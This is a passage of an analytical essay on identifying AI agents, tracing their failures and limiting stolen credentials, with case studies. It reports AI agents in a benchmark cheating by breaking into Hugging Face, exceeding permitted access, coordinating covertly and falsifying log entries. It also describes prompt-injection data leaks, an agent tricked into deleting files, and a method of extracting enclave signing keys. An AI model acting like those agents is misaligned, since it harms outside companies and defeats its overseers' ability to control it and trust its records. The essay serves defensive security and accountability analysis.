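Blaming the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the harm is a convention, and it matters who sets it. In Ana's case, the comparison agent might have recommended a poisoned page, the hotel instance might have obeyed it, and the payment agent might have paid for forty rooms without asking. Correcting any one of these actions would have prevented her loss. The comparison agent is at fault under this convention because it acted first, but Ana's bank might reasonably blame the payment agent.

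Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of system in the collection, and over runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

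| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Every log already showed which agent had taken each step, yet the model still blamed the wrong agent almost half the time. Even its 53.5% accuracy may overstate how well it traced failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

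An investigator may only need to know roughly where to look. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues both also count near misses. When Zhang and colleagues accepted answers within five steps of the mistake, reading the whole log succeeded in 43.1% of runs by the one hand-built system. But some of those runs had fewer than 18 steps, and a margin that covers up to 11 steps makes the task much easier in such short runs. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

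All three methods did better across many failures, correctly identifying the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. This is only one system, but it suggests that a persistent identifier could be useful even when most individual verdicts are unreliable. A travel company that collects 200 doubtful verdicts under stable names may still learn that its comparison agent needs attention.

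The 2026 studies use larger collections of failed runs and try to make the correct answers more reliable. *ReCast* (2026) uses part of Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they knew the cause without asking experts. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a similar set, Aegis-Bench, with 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs. That is an average of 2.6 errors per run, which may be closer to real failures, since these often involve more than one error. Inserted errors may still be easier to spot than errors agents make themselves.

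Other studies make the task more like a real investigation. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) normally withholds the correct answer to the original question, since real investigators often don't have it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the one-step-at-a-time method found the right step in 25.5% of failures in automatically generated systems when the model had the answer, and in 15.3% when it didn't. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models to explain what went wrong and what the agent should have done, and has another model grade the explanation. An explanation is more useful than a step number to someone deciding whether Ana, the travel company or a stranger should pay.

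GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do much better than it did in 2025. But investigators found in the summer of 2026 that current models still make mistakes on large cases.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion ended on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said the company had recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours. The company still didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone could download.

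The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test their ability to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls involving roles in its internal research systems, but nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face.

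On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at an outside storage service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

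None of these clues would have been convincing alone. The hostname could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The storage account belonged to someone whose password had leaked, so anyone might have been using it. Several thieves could have obtained the credentials. The case became strong because two companies with separate records found the same credentials and the same account.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of model usage working out which instances had done what. They estimate that about 1,200 instances used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the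 action that had produced each one. They concluded that the instances in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The instances had named themselves, and the investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", which began two of the names, referred to a phase of a project. The investigators could have avoided this mistake and matched messages to transcripts much faster if the internal service that carried the messages had stored an identifier issued by OpenAI with each one. Until early July, OpenAI had deliberately given many test runs the same credential for that service. It removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but that change alone did not give each run its own credential.

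One instance acted as a coordinator, and nine of the 30 instances that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received assignments that led back to it. The ancestor links that Chan and colleagues propose would have missed this relationship, because OpenAI had started the instances separately and the coordinator recruited them later by message. An investigator who relied on the links would have seen hundreds of instances that appeared unrelated.

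The investigators also disagreed about the motive. In a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the instances were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Their account is probably better, because they had access to far more of the instances' reasoning.

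OpenAI's strongest evidence about why the instances cheated came from comparing tasks, which didn't require identifying any individual instance. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the instances discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that hopeless tasks led the instances to cheat.

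Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and in about 7% of them an instance had falsified some entries, though the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were only small, obvious tests. OpenAI reported that no manipulation it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These reports are hard to reconcile unless those logs were separate from the transcripts given to the outside investigators. Signing each log entry would show who wrote it and expose later changes, but the entry could still be false when it was signed.

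Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, including overlooking a large amount of data, and expect they missed others.

### What agent identifiers would have changed

Even if OpenAI had given every instance its own signed identifier before the tests began, Hugging Face's logs would still have contained the wrong names. On 10 July, one instance found 14 working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and shared them with the other instances. A request made with one of these credentials is logged under that user's name. The instance had no reason to add its own identifier, and Hugging Face did not require one.

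Hugging Face could have refused all requests without an agent identifier, but people also use its service, often through scripts that look much like agents. OpenAI could have signed all traffic leaving its network so that the instances couldn't omit the signature, but much of the attack came from someone else's server.

Identifiers would have been more useful inside OpenAI, which controlled the machines and could have made its services record the identifiers. If they had allowed OpenAI to recognise the attack on 13 July instead of 20 July, it would have gained time, much as in the scam-call case. The extra week wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which had already cut off the intruders, but instances were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

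But OpenAI had already traced some of the earlier activity correctly. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run whose instances were using the internal service in unauthorised ways. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They knew which test was responsible but didn't recognise how serious the problem was, and a better identifier wouldn't have corrected that judgement.

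OpenAI now believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate with hindsight, so the system might do worse against an unfamiliar problem. Still, monitoring the instances' reasoning seems more likely to have prevented this attack than knowing their identities.

### Blaming the wrong party

Tracing can lead to innocent people. The instances found credentials belonging to 14 users, and if Hugging Face had looked only at account names, it might have suspected those customers. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 proposal that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations against users who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend making any compromise of an ID obvious to everyone who can see the ID.

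Names without signatures can mislead people too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face amended its account on 29 July to clarify that the agents hadn't compromised Modal, a cloud company, but had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left exposed. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face made a further correction on 30 July to say that an unknown party had set up the program and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of an existing cybersecurity benchmark. Anyone who trusted the label might have blamed the benchmark's developers. A requirement for signed names would have helped here, because the benchmark's developers hadn't signed the program.

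How often a signature leads to the wrong person depends on how much of the fraud is committed through hijacked agents. Suppose 100,000 people use shopping agents, and 100 of them each commit one fraud under their own identifiers. Suppose criminals also hijack the agents of 100 honest users, through theft or planted instructions, and commit one fraud with each. Half of the frauds then lead to an innocent person, even though about 99.9% of honest users never had their agents hijacked. If 80 of the 100 fraudsters realise that their signatures identify them and each hijacks an honest user's agent instead, the share rises to 180 out of 200, or 90%. So signatures might become less reliable as evidence of guilt once criminals know that investigators depend on them.

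Chan and colleagues reply that IDs shouldn't be the only or the conclusive evidence in an investigation. This is sensible, but the other evidence has to be independent. A valid certificate, a valid token and a signed booking aren't three independent pieces of evidence against Ana, because all three would be valid but misleading if one thief controlled the instance that held the key and the token. The evidence against OpenAI was better because it came from two companies' separate records. In Ana's case, the investigator could compare the hotel's log with the travel company's transcript, check what the web page contained at the time, and ask who profited from the bookings.

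Ana may have trouble getting that evidence, because the travel company holds the transcript and might prefer her to pay for the rooms. An identity scheme that lets the hotel find her should also let her see what the agent read and did in her name.

The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the hotel wants to do with it. Blocking instance 617 for an hour based on a signature is reasonable, because a mistaken block does little harm and the hotel can reverse it. Charging Ana €24,000 for forty rooms at €600 each should require evidence of what caused the bookings.

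## Does it limit the spread of access, or make a stolen credential worth more?

Suppose a thief steals the comparison agent's credential, which allows only searches for hotel rooms. The search results include a note in which an employee left the password to the hotel group's booking system. The thief logs in, finds that the account has administrator rights, and creates several new accounts. This is credential escalation, in which an agent, or an attacker using one, exploits a permission to gain others.

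Giving each agent its own identity can make it harder for a thief to escalate privileges, because each agent starts with less access. But if many services accept the same identity, a thief who steals its credential may not need to escalate. The thief's logins would all be valid, with no need to break any cryptography.

### How one permission becomes several

An agent that borrows a person's login starts with far more access than it needs. Ana may only want her agent to find a flight confirmation in her email, but with her password it can read the whole mailbox and get into any shop account whose password can be reset by email. Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that with a borrowed login, nobody can give the agent less access than the person who launched it. Companies can use service accounts instead, but these often have no owner or expiry date,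 so nobody is responsible for checking what they can do.

Lasting accounts also tend to collect permissions. Suppose the travel company's agent gets access to the flight system in January, to expense claims in March, and to customers' passport details in June for a single visa project. In December it still has all three, because removing one might break something. Reviewing such accounts takes a lot of work. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 500 employees would have 72,000 to review. At five minutes each, the review would take 6,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for three people.

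Permissions can also grow during delegation, even when everyone intends to narrow them. Otsuka and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't reliably tell whether the next agent in a chain is getting narrower permissions than the one before. "Manage bookings" might only allow changing dates at the travel company, but also allow sending refunds to a new card at the hotel group. If the hotel group's server matches the two permissions by name, the comparison agent could then issue refunds.

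Something similar happens with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that logs in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each tool. An agent that logged in to search for rooms could also cancel bookings.

### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need any permissions of their own if they can use those of a trusted program. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates program code, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which customers couldn't change, according to *Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes. A customer named the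 billing file as the place for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, so a stronger proof of identity wouldn't have helped. The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from the administrator, and the check didn't determine which applied. In a better design, the customer opens the output file and passes the compiler a handle to it, so a customer who can't open the billing file has no handle to pass.

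Tokens that name both the user and the agent can help in a similar way, if the service checks both. Suppose a stranger gives Ana's booking number to the travel company's agent and asks it to cancel her room. The agent has permission to cancel bookings, but the hotel can refuse because the token shows that the agent is acting for the stranger. Agents that serve a team need a similar check on what they reveal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. Otherwise, an agent that can read the salary database might reveal salaries to anyone who asks in the chat channel.

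These checks don't stop prompt injection, because the agent is still working for Ana when it obeys the attacker. In May 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious post on the code-hosting site GitHub could make an AI assistant leak code from its user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of "an identity and permission boundary" around the assistant. The missing permission boundary mattered, because an assistant that could read only the public repository would have had nothing private to leak. Giving the assistant its own identity would not have prevented the leak if it could still read both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

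### What separate identities make possible

If the travel company's hotel and refund agents have separate accounts, a thief who steals the hotel agent's credential can't issue refunds. Separate accounts also make it easier to remove permissions. If the company's logs show that the hotel agent hasn't opened a passport record for 90 days, an engineer can withdraw that permission with little risk. On a shared account, the engineer can't tell which agent might still need it. This is one of the better arguments for a persistent name, since an agent with a new name every day would never build up 90 days of history.

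Kalyanasundaram suggests specific permissions, such as allowing an agent to read records but not delete them, or to change accounts only during the month-end close. A company can also bind tokens to a key, so that somebody who copies only the token can't use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe token vaults, which keep the real credential and give the agent a reference to it. When the agent needs to call a service, the vault either makes the call itself or supplies a token for that one call. A thief who steals the reference gains very little. But a hijacked agent can still use the vault in the normal way, and a thief who breaks into the vault could find many agents' credentials.

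When an agent runs as many instances, a spending limit on each one may not cap the total loss. If each instance can spend €600, hijacking one costs the company at most €600. But if the attacker can make that instance start 200 others, each with its own €600 allowance, the possible loss rises to €120,600. To prevent this, new instances should share their parent's allowance instead of getting their own.

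### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment while it is valid, it will have on average half of its validity period left. That is 4,380 hours for a one-year key and half an hour for a one-hour credential. The one-year key is useful to the thief for 8,760 times as long, provided that nobody notices the theft.

If the owner notices and revokes the key D hours after the theft, and the key's full lifetime is L hours, the average useful time falls to

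D − D²/(2L)

as long as D is no more than L. With a one-year key and a delay of 12 days, or 288 hours, this comes to about 283 hours. The one-hour credential is still better by a factor of more than 500, but noticing the theft within 12 days removes over 90% of the one-year key's exposure.

A thief who sends one request per second can make 1,800 requests in half an hour. If the hotel accepts at most ten bookings an hour from any one agent, the thief can make only about five bookings in that time.

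The calculation also assumes that the thief takes only the short-lived credential. But an agent needs a way to get its next one, and many applications use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential they exchange for new access tokens. A thief who can use the refresh token can keep getting access tokens until somebody revokes it.

### One identity for twenty services

Suppose Ana's agent uses 20 services, and each credential it holds has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The expected number of services exposed that year is 0.2, whether the agent has a separate credential for each service (20 × 0.01) or one credential that works for all of them (0.01 × 20).

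Ana loses access to the same number of services on average either way, but the risks are different. With separate credentials, she has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one theft if the thefts are independent, and usually only one service will be affected. With the shared credential, she has a 1% chance of losing all 20 at once. That is worse than 20 separate thefts, because one thief can combine what each service offers. Someone with access to Ana's calendar, email and bank could wait until she is on a plane, send a payment, and delete the bank's warning email.

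The 1% chance of theft probably won't stay the same either. Thieves will put more effort into stealing a credential that works at 20 services. But Ana can protect one key better than 20, for instance by keeping it in a security chip. If this reduces the chance of theft to 0.1%, the single identity exposes a tenth as many services on average. The chip wouldn't help against malware that uses it without copying the key.

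Ana's agent can avoid much of this trade-off by using the same name everywhere but a different token for each service. A thief who copies the hotel's token can't use it at the bank. But the key that proves the agent's name is still valuable if it alone is enough to get new tokens, so the bank should ask Ana herself before granting any permission she hasn't already approved.

A good reputation also makes an agent's key worth stealing. Suppose the hotel asks new agents for a deposit, but lets agents with two years of honest bookings reserve forty rooms without one. A thief who steals an established agent's key could immediately do the same. The hotel could limit the damage by waiving the deposit only for bookings of the agent's usual size, so an agent that has always booked one or two rooms would still have to pay a deposit for forty.

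### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. In 2025, many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, later reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment, and took customers' tokens from there. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the cloud environment. A later summary of the investigation mentions stolen secrets and code, which the intruder may have used to get in.

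Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They copied large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. One affected customer, Cloudflare, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in its stolen data. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

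One intrusion exposed many customers' tokens because Drift held them in the same cloud environment. Each customer had given Drift its own token, which should otherwise have kept a theft from spreading. The thieves could also use the tokens from their own computers. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, so customers could have blocked these requests by accepting the tokens only from those addresses. Binding each token to a key might also have blocked them, unless Drift had stored the keys beside the tokens. Neither measure would necessarily have stopped an intruder who sent requests from inside Drift's systems.

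Narrow permissions did limit one part of the attack. On 9 August, a thief used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the tokens gave no access to the companies' other accounts, because they covered only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

Drift's separate identity helped mainly with the clean-up. Because Salesforce treated Drift as a distinct application, Salesforce and Salesloft could revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once on 20 August. Customers could also search their logs for Drift's activity. Those who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves.

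Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the passwords and keys that the thieves had already found. Customers had to replace those separately, and at first they had little reason to think they needed to. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but didn't indicate that tokens had been stolen. Google published its warning six days later.

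### Stealing the issuer's key

A thief who has the issuer's signing key can sign a new credential for any agent the issuer covers, and another when that one expires. One-hour credentials don't limit this theft, because the thief can keep signing new ones for as long as services trust the issuer's key. DigiNotar's intruder could sign certificates for websites in this way, and in the July 2026 attack a stolen signing key gave OpenAI's agents administrator access.

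The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a similar case. Microsoft created a key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys, so this one still worked in May 2023, when Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, was using it to forge tokens.

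The key should only have worked for consumer email. But Microsoft hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish consumer keys from business keys, so its business email service accepted both. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group try phishing instead, a good sign that the forged tokens had stopped working. It investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. When the review ended nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know which was right, or whether the group had taken other keys.

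If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the key would have stopped working more than two years before the attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing such keys automatically, perhaps every month, and keeping them in isolated systems. It also recommends using separate keys for separate customers, so that one theft exposes fewer of them. The travel company could use one issuing key for hotel agents and another for refund agents. Separate keys only help if services check which agents each key covers. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but they didn't help because this kind of check was missing.

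As another defence, Google gives each token a unique number and, where possible, records the number in a database when it issues the token. A forged token has a valid signature but no matching record, so Google can reject it. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider for logins can't use this approach. This seriously limits its use for agents, which often work across companies. The Lisbon hotel can't see the travel company's database. It could ask the travel company to confirm each credential, but then it couldn't accept bookings while the travel company's system was down.

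### Does identity limit access by itself?

If the travel company gave each of its 1,000 instances a unique, perfectly secure identity and changed nothing else, every instance could still book, cancel and refund, so a hijacked one could do as much damage as before. Tokens that each allow only one booking of up to €600 would sharply reduce the possible damage, even if all the instances shared one identity.

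An agent's permissions limit how far access can spread. Separate identities make narrow permissions easier to assign, review and withdraw, and should reduce escalation when those permissions are in place. If the company instead lets a lasting identity keep every permission it has ever received, stealing its credential becomes more damaging each year.

The controls it needs depend on what a thief might take.

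| What the thief has | What one-hour credentials achieve | What else limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A copied access token | The token expires within the hour | Binding the token to a key |
| A copy of the agent's current key | The key stops working within the hour | Narrow permissions and limits on spending and speed |
| A refresh token | Very little, since the thief can get new access tokens | Binding it to a key, revoking it quickly, and not storing many customers' tokens together |
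| Control of the running agent | Very little, since the agent keeps renewing its credentials | Limits that the agent can't change, and a way to stop the instance |
| The issuer's signing key | Nothing, since the thief can sign new credentials | Isolated storage, frequent replacement, and a record of every credential issued |

A hijacked agent may ignore limits written into its prompt, so another system has to enforce them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends putting a gateway between the agent and the services it uses, with a separate system deciding whether to allow each request. The gateway can also connect agents to older services by exchanging the agent's token for an ordinary API key. The older service then receives only the API key, so if that key allows refunds, an attacker who takes over the gateway can issue them, however narrow the agents' own tokens were.

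Asking people to approve risky actions helps only if they aren't asked too often. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that users may face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. Ana might carefully read a request to spend €24,000 on 40 rooms if it is the only one she gets that week, but she is much less likely to if her agent has already asked her to approve 60 searches that morning.

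The company also has to remove an agent's access when it retires. Kalyanasundaram recommends also removing any sub-agents and permissions derived from that agent. Otherwise the travel company could shut down its visa project and delete the main agent, but leave a helper that can still read customers' passports.

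## Does it prevent impersonation?

If the Lisbon hotel accepts only signed requests, a stranger's agent can't get a request accepted just by claiming to be the travel company's agent. Signatures are very good at preventing this, but they are much less effective against other kinds of impersonation, because most don't require the impostor to forge anything.

| Kind of impersonation | Example | Do signatures stop it? |
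|---|---|---|
| An agent poses as its user | Ana's agent logs in with her password | Not while the hotel accepts the password alone |
| An agent poses as another agent | A stranger's agent uses the name of the travel company's agent | Yes, unless the stranger has the key |
| An agent poses as a human | An agent writes to the hotel as "Maria, a guest" | No, the agent leaves out its signature |
| A human poses as an agent | Somebody types posts and publishes them under an agent's name | No, a person can use the agent's key |
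| A copy presents the original's credential | A thief runs a copied instance, key included | No, unless hardware keeps the key from being copied |
| One operator poses as many agents | A hotel owner registers 88 agents to review the hotel | No, all 88 signatures are valid |

An agent can easily pose as a human by leaving its requests unsigned, since people don't normally sign theirs. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, and require visitors who fail to show an agent ID or accept restrictions. They see this as an interim measure because software keeps getting better at passing. For the longer term, they mention proof of personhood, which lets someone show that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. Keeping agents from posing as humans may therefore require a new credential for humans, and Ana could still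 lend hers to her agent.

People can also deceive an agent about who they are. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the permanent user ID was not the owner's and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it judged by the name and the tone of the messages, and complied with requests to shut down its system, delete files and hand over administrator access. The suggested fix is to write the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This is one case, but it shows that a persistent identifier protects an agent only if the agent checks it every time.

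### A genuine ID on the wrong agent

Chan and colleagues list three threats: altered IDs, forged IDs, and instance spoofing, in which an attacker uses somebody else's genuine ID for their own instance. Encryption and the issuer's signature address the first two but not the third. Instance spoofing is hardest to stop when the ID holder is software.

Suppose a thief copies all of the travel company's hotel instance, including its prompt, memory and signing key. When the hotel sends a random number to sign, the copy signs it correctly. The hotel could ask about last month's bookings, but the copy has them in its memory too. A person whose smart card is stolen will eventually notice it is missing, but here the original instance keeps running and nothing seems wrong.

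The hotel can sometimes detect a copy by giving the instance a new secret number at the end of each visit and asking for it at the start of the next. If the copy visits first, it gets the new number, and the original later presents an old one. This suggests that two instances are using one identity, but the hotel can't tell which is genuine, and it may already have accepted a fraudulent booking from the copy. An honest instance that crashed and restarted from a backup would also present an old number.

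Chan and colleagues point out that users could also willingly lend their IDs, or use them to buy something for someone else, much as adults buy alcohol for minors. They expect some users to hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. This is a modest argument for persistence, because users wouldn't worry about the reputation of an ID they planned to discard soon.

### Tying a credential to a machine

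Hardware attestation can prevent the copying. Many server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. An agent could get a credential like this:

1. The processor loads the agent's software into the protected area and computes a hash of it.
2. The software generates a key pair there. The signing key never leaves.
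3. The processor signs a statement that contains the hash and the new public key. The key it uses has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer.
4. The issuer checks the statement, compares the hash with the version it has approved, and signs a credential for that public key.

A thief who copies the instance's files now gets everything except the signing key, so the copy can't use the credential. Attestation also helps against an operator who keeps an agent's name but secretly changes the model behind it, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists as a separate threat. If the attested hash covers the model's weights, changing the model changes the hash, and the issuer can refuse to renew the credential. The operator would also need new approval for every legitimate update.

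All of this depends on the processor keeping its own keys secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server by placing a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recording the data passing through.

The encryption was deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looked the same when encrypted. To produce a signature, the processor uses a one-time secret number k. It works through k a few bits at a time, reading an entry from a table in memory for each group of bits. The attackers recorded what each encrypted entry looked like and then watched which ones the processor read. If each group had four bits, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 readings would reveal all 256 bits of k.

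Knowing k for a single signature is enough to calculate the signing key. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme,

s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

where h is the hash of the message, r and s are the signature, n is a public constant and d is the signing key. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack on secure enclaves that takes three minutes once attackers have physical access to the server and have modified its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and the work took tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

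An attacker needs physical access to only one machine, which could be their own. Chuang and colleagues could use the extracted key to sign false statements for software running on any unprotected computer. They could also present an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it were theirs. This is instance spoofing against the mechanism meant to prevent it, and it matters for agents because large models usually run on graphics processors.

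The flaw will remain for some time. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, because it never meant its protection to cover physical attacks. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption in its existing chips. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure buildings, which some blockchain projects have begun to do. The hotel would then rely partly on a data centre's locks and guards.

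How much this matters depends on whom the hotel is worried about. If the travel company rents servers from a large cloud provider, a thief on another continent still can't copy the agent's key this way. But if the travel company is dishonest and has its own server room, it can attach the circuit board itself. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain projects that used TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operator, even though the chipmakers rely on the operator for physical security. A regulator who used attestation to check up on an agent's operator would be making the same mistake.

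### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. Some appeared to found a religion and call for the end of humanity, which attracted worldwide attention. The agents had accounts, followers and reputation scores, but the site did very little to verify who or what was behind them.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a database key within minutes, in code that the site sent to every visitor. Moltbook hadn't set any access rules, so the key opened the whole database. The database held about 1.5 million API tokens, including one for every registered agent, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. It also held private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. Moltbook fixed the flaws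 about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Signing keys would have helped with the stolen credentials. Moltbook stored the secret tokens that its agents used to log in. If the agents had signed their requests instead, the site would have needed only their public keys, and a thief can't log in with a public key. But outsiders could also change the database, and they still could for 75 minutes after the first fix. An attacker could have replaced a famous agent's public key with their own, or rewritten its old posts. Readers could have detected this only if the agent had signed each post and the readers had obtained its real public key from a source other than Moltbook.

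The database also linked the 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple loop, so Sybil attacks are a concern, but the ratio alone doesn't show that anyone did this to deceive people. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), only about 185,000 of the agents posted or commented during the study, or about 11 per owner. The comments provide better evidence of abuse. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 32% of them, with timing coordinated to within a second. After the site intervened, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%.

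It was also unclear how many of the accounts were run by agents rather than people. People could publish a post under an agent's name with an ordinary web request, and the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify which posts came from people. Li tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents normally run on a schedule, so their posts should be evenly spaced. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, which suggests a schedule. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.4, which suggests a person.

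Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that people were steering only 15–20% of active posters. Neither figure is reliable. An agent that reacts to news will post irregularly, and a person can write posts for an agent to publish on schedule. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. This suggests that those owners were paying close attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

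Giving every agent a key wouldn't have shown whether an agent or its owner wrote a post, because the owner can write it and have the agent sign it. The distinction isn't always clear anyway. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts spam by itself may be doing what its owner wanted. A reliable link to the owner would usually be more useful to an investigator than knowing which of them wrote the post.

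### One operator with many valid names

The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* classes both Sybil attacks and stolen credentials as "spoofing", but they need different defences. Someone using a stolen credential is posing as its owner. In a Sybil attack, the attacker owns every identity they use, so verifying that each identity belongs to its user does not stop the attack.

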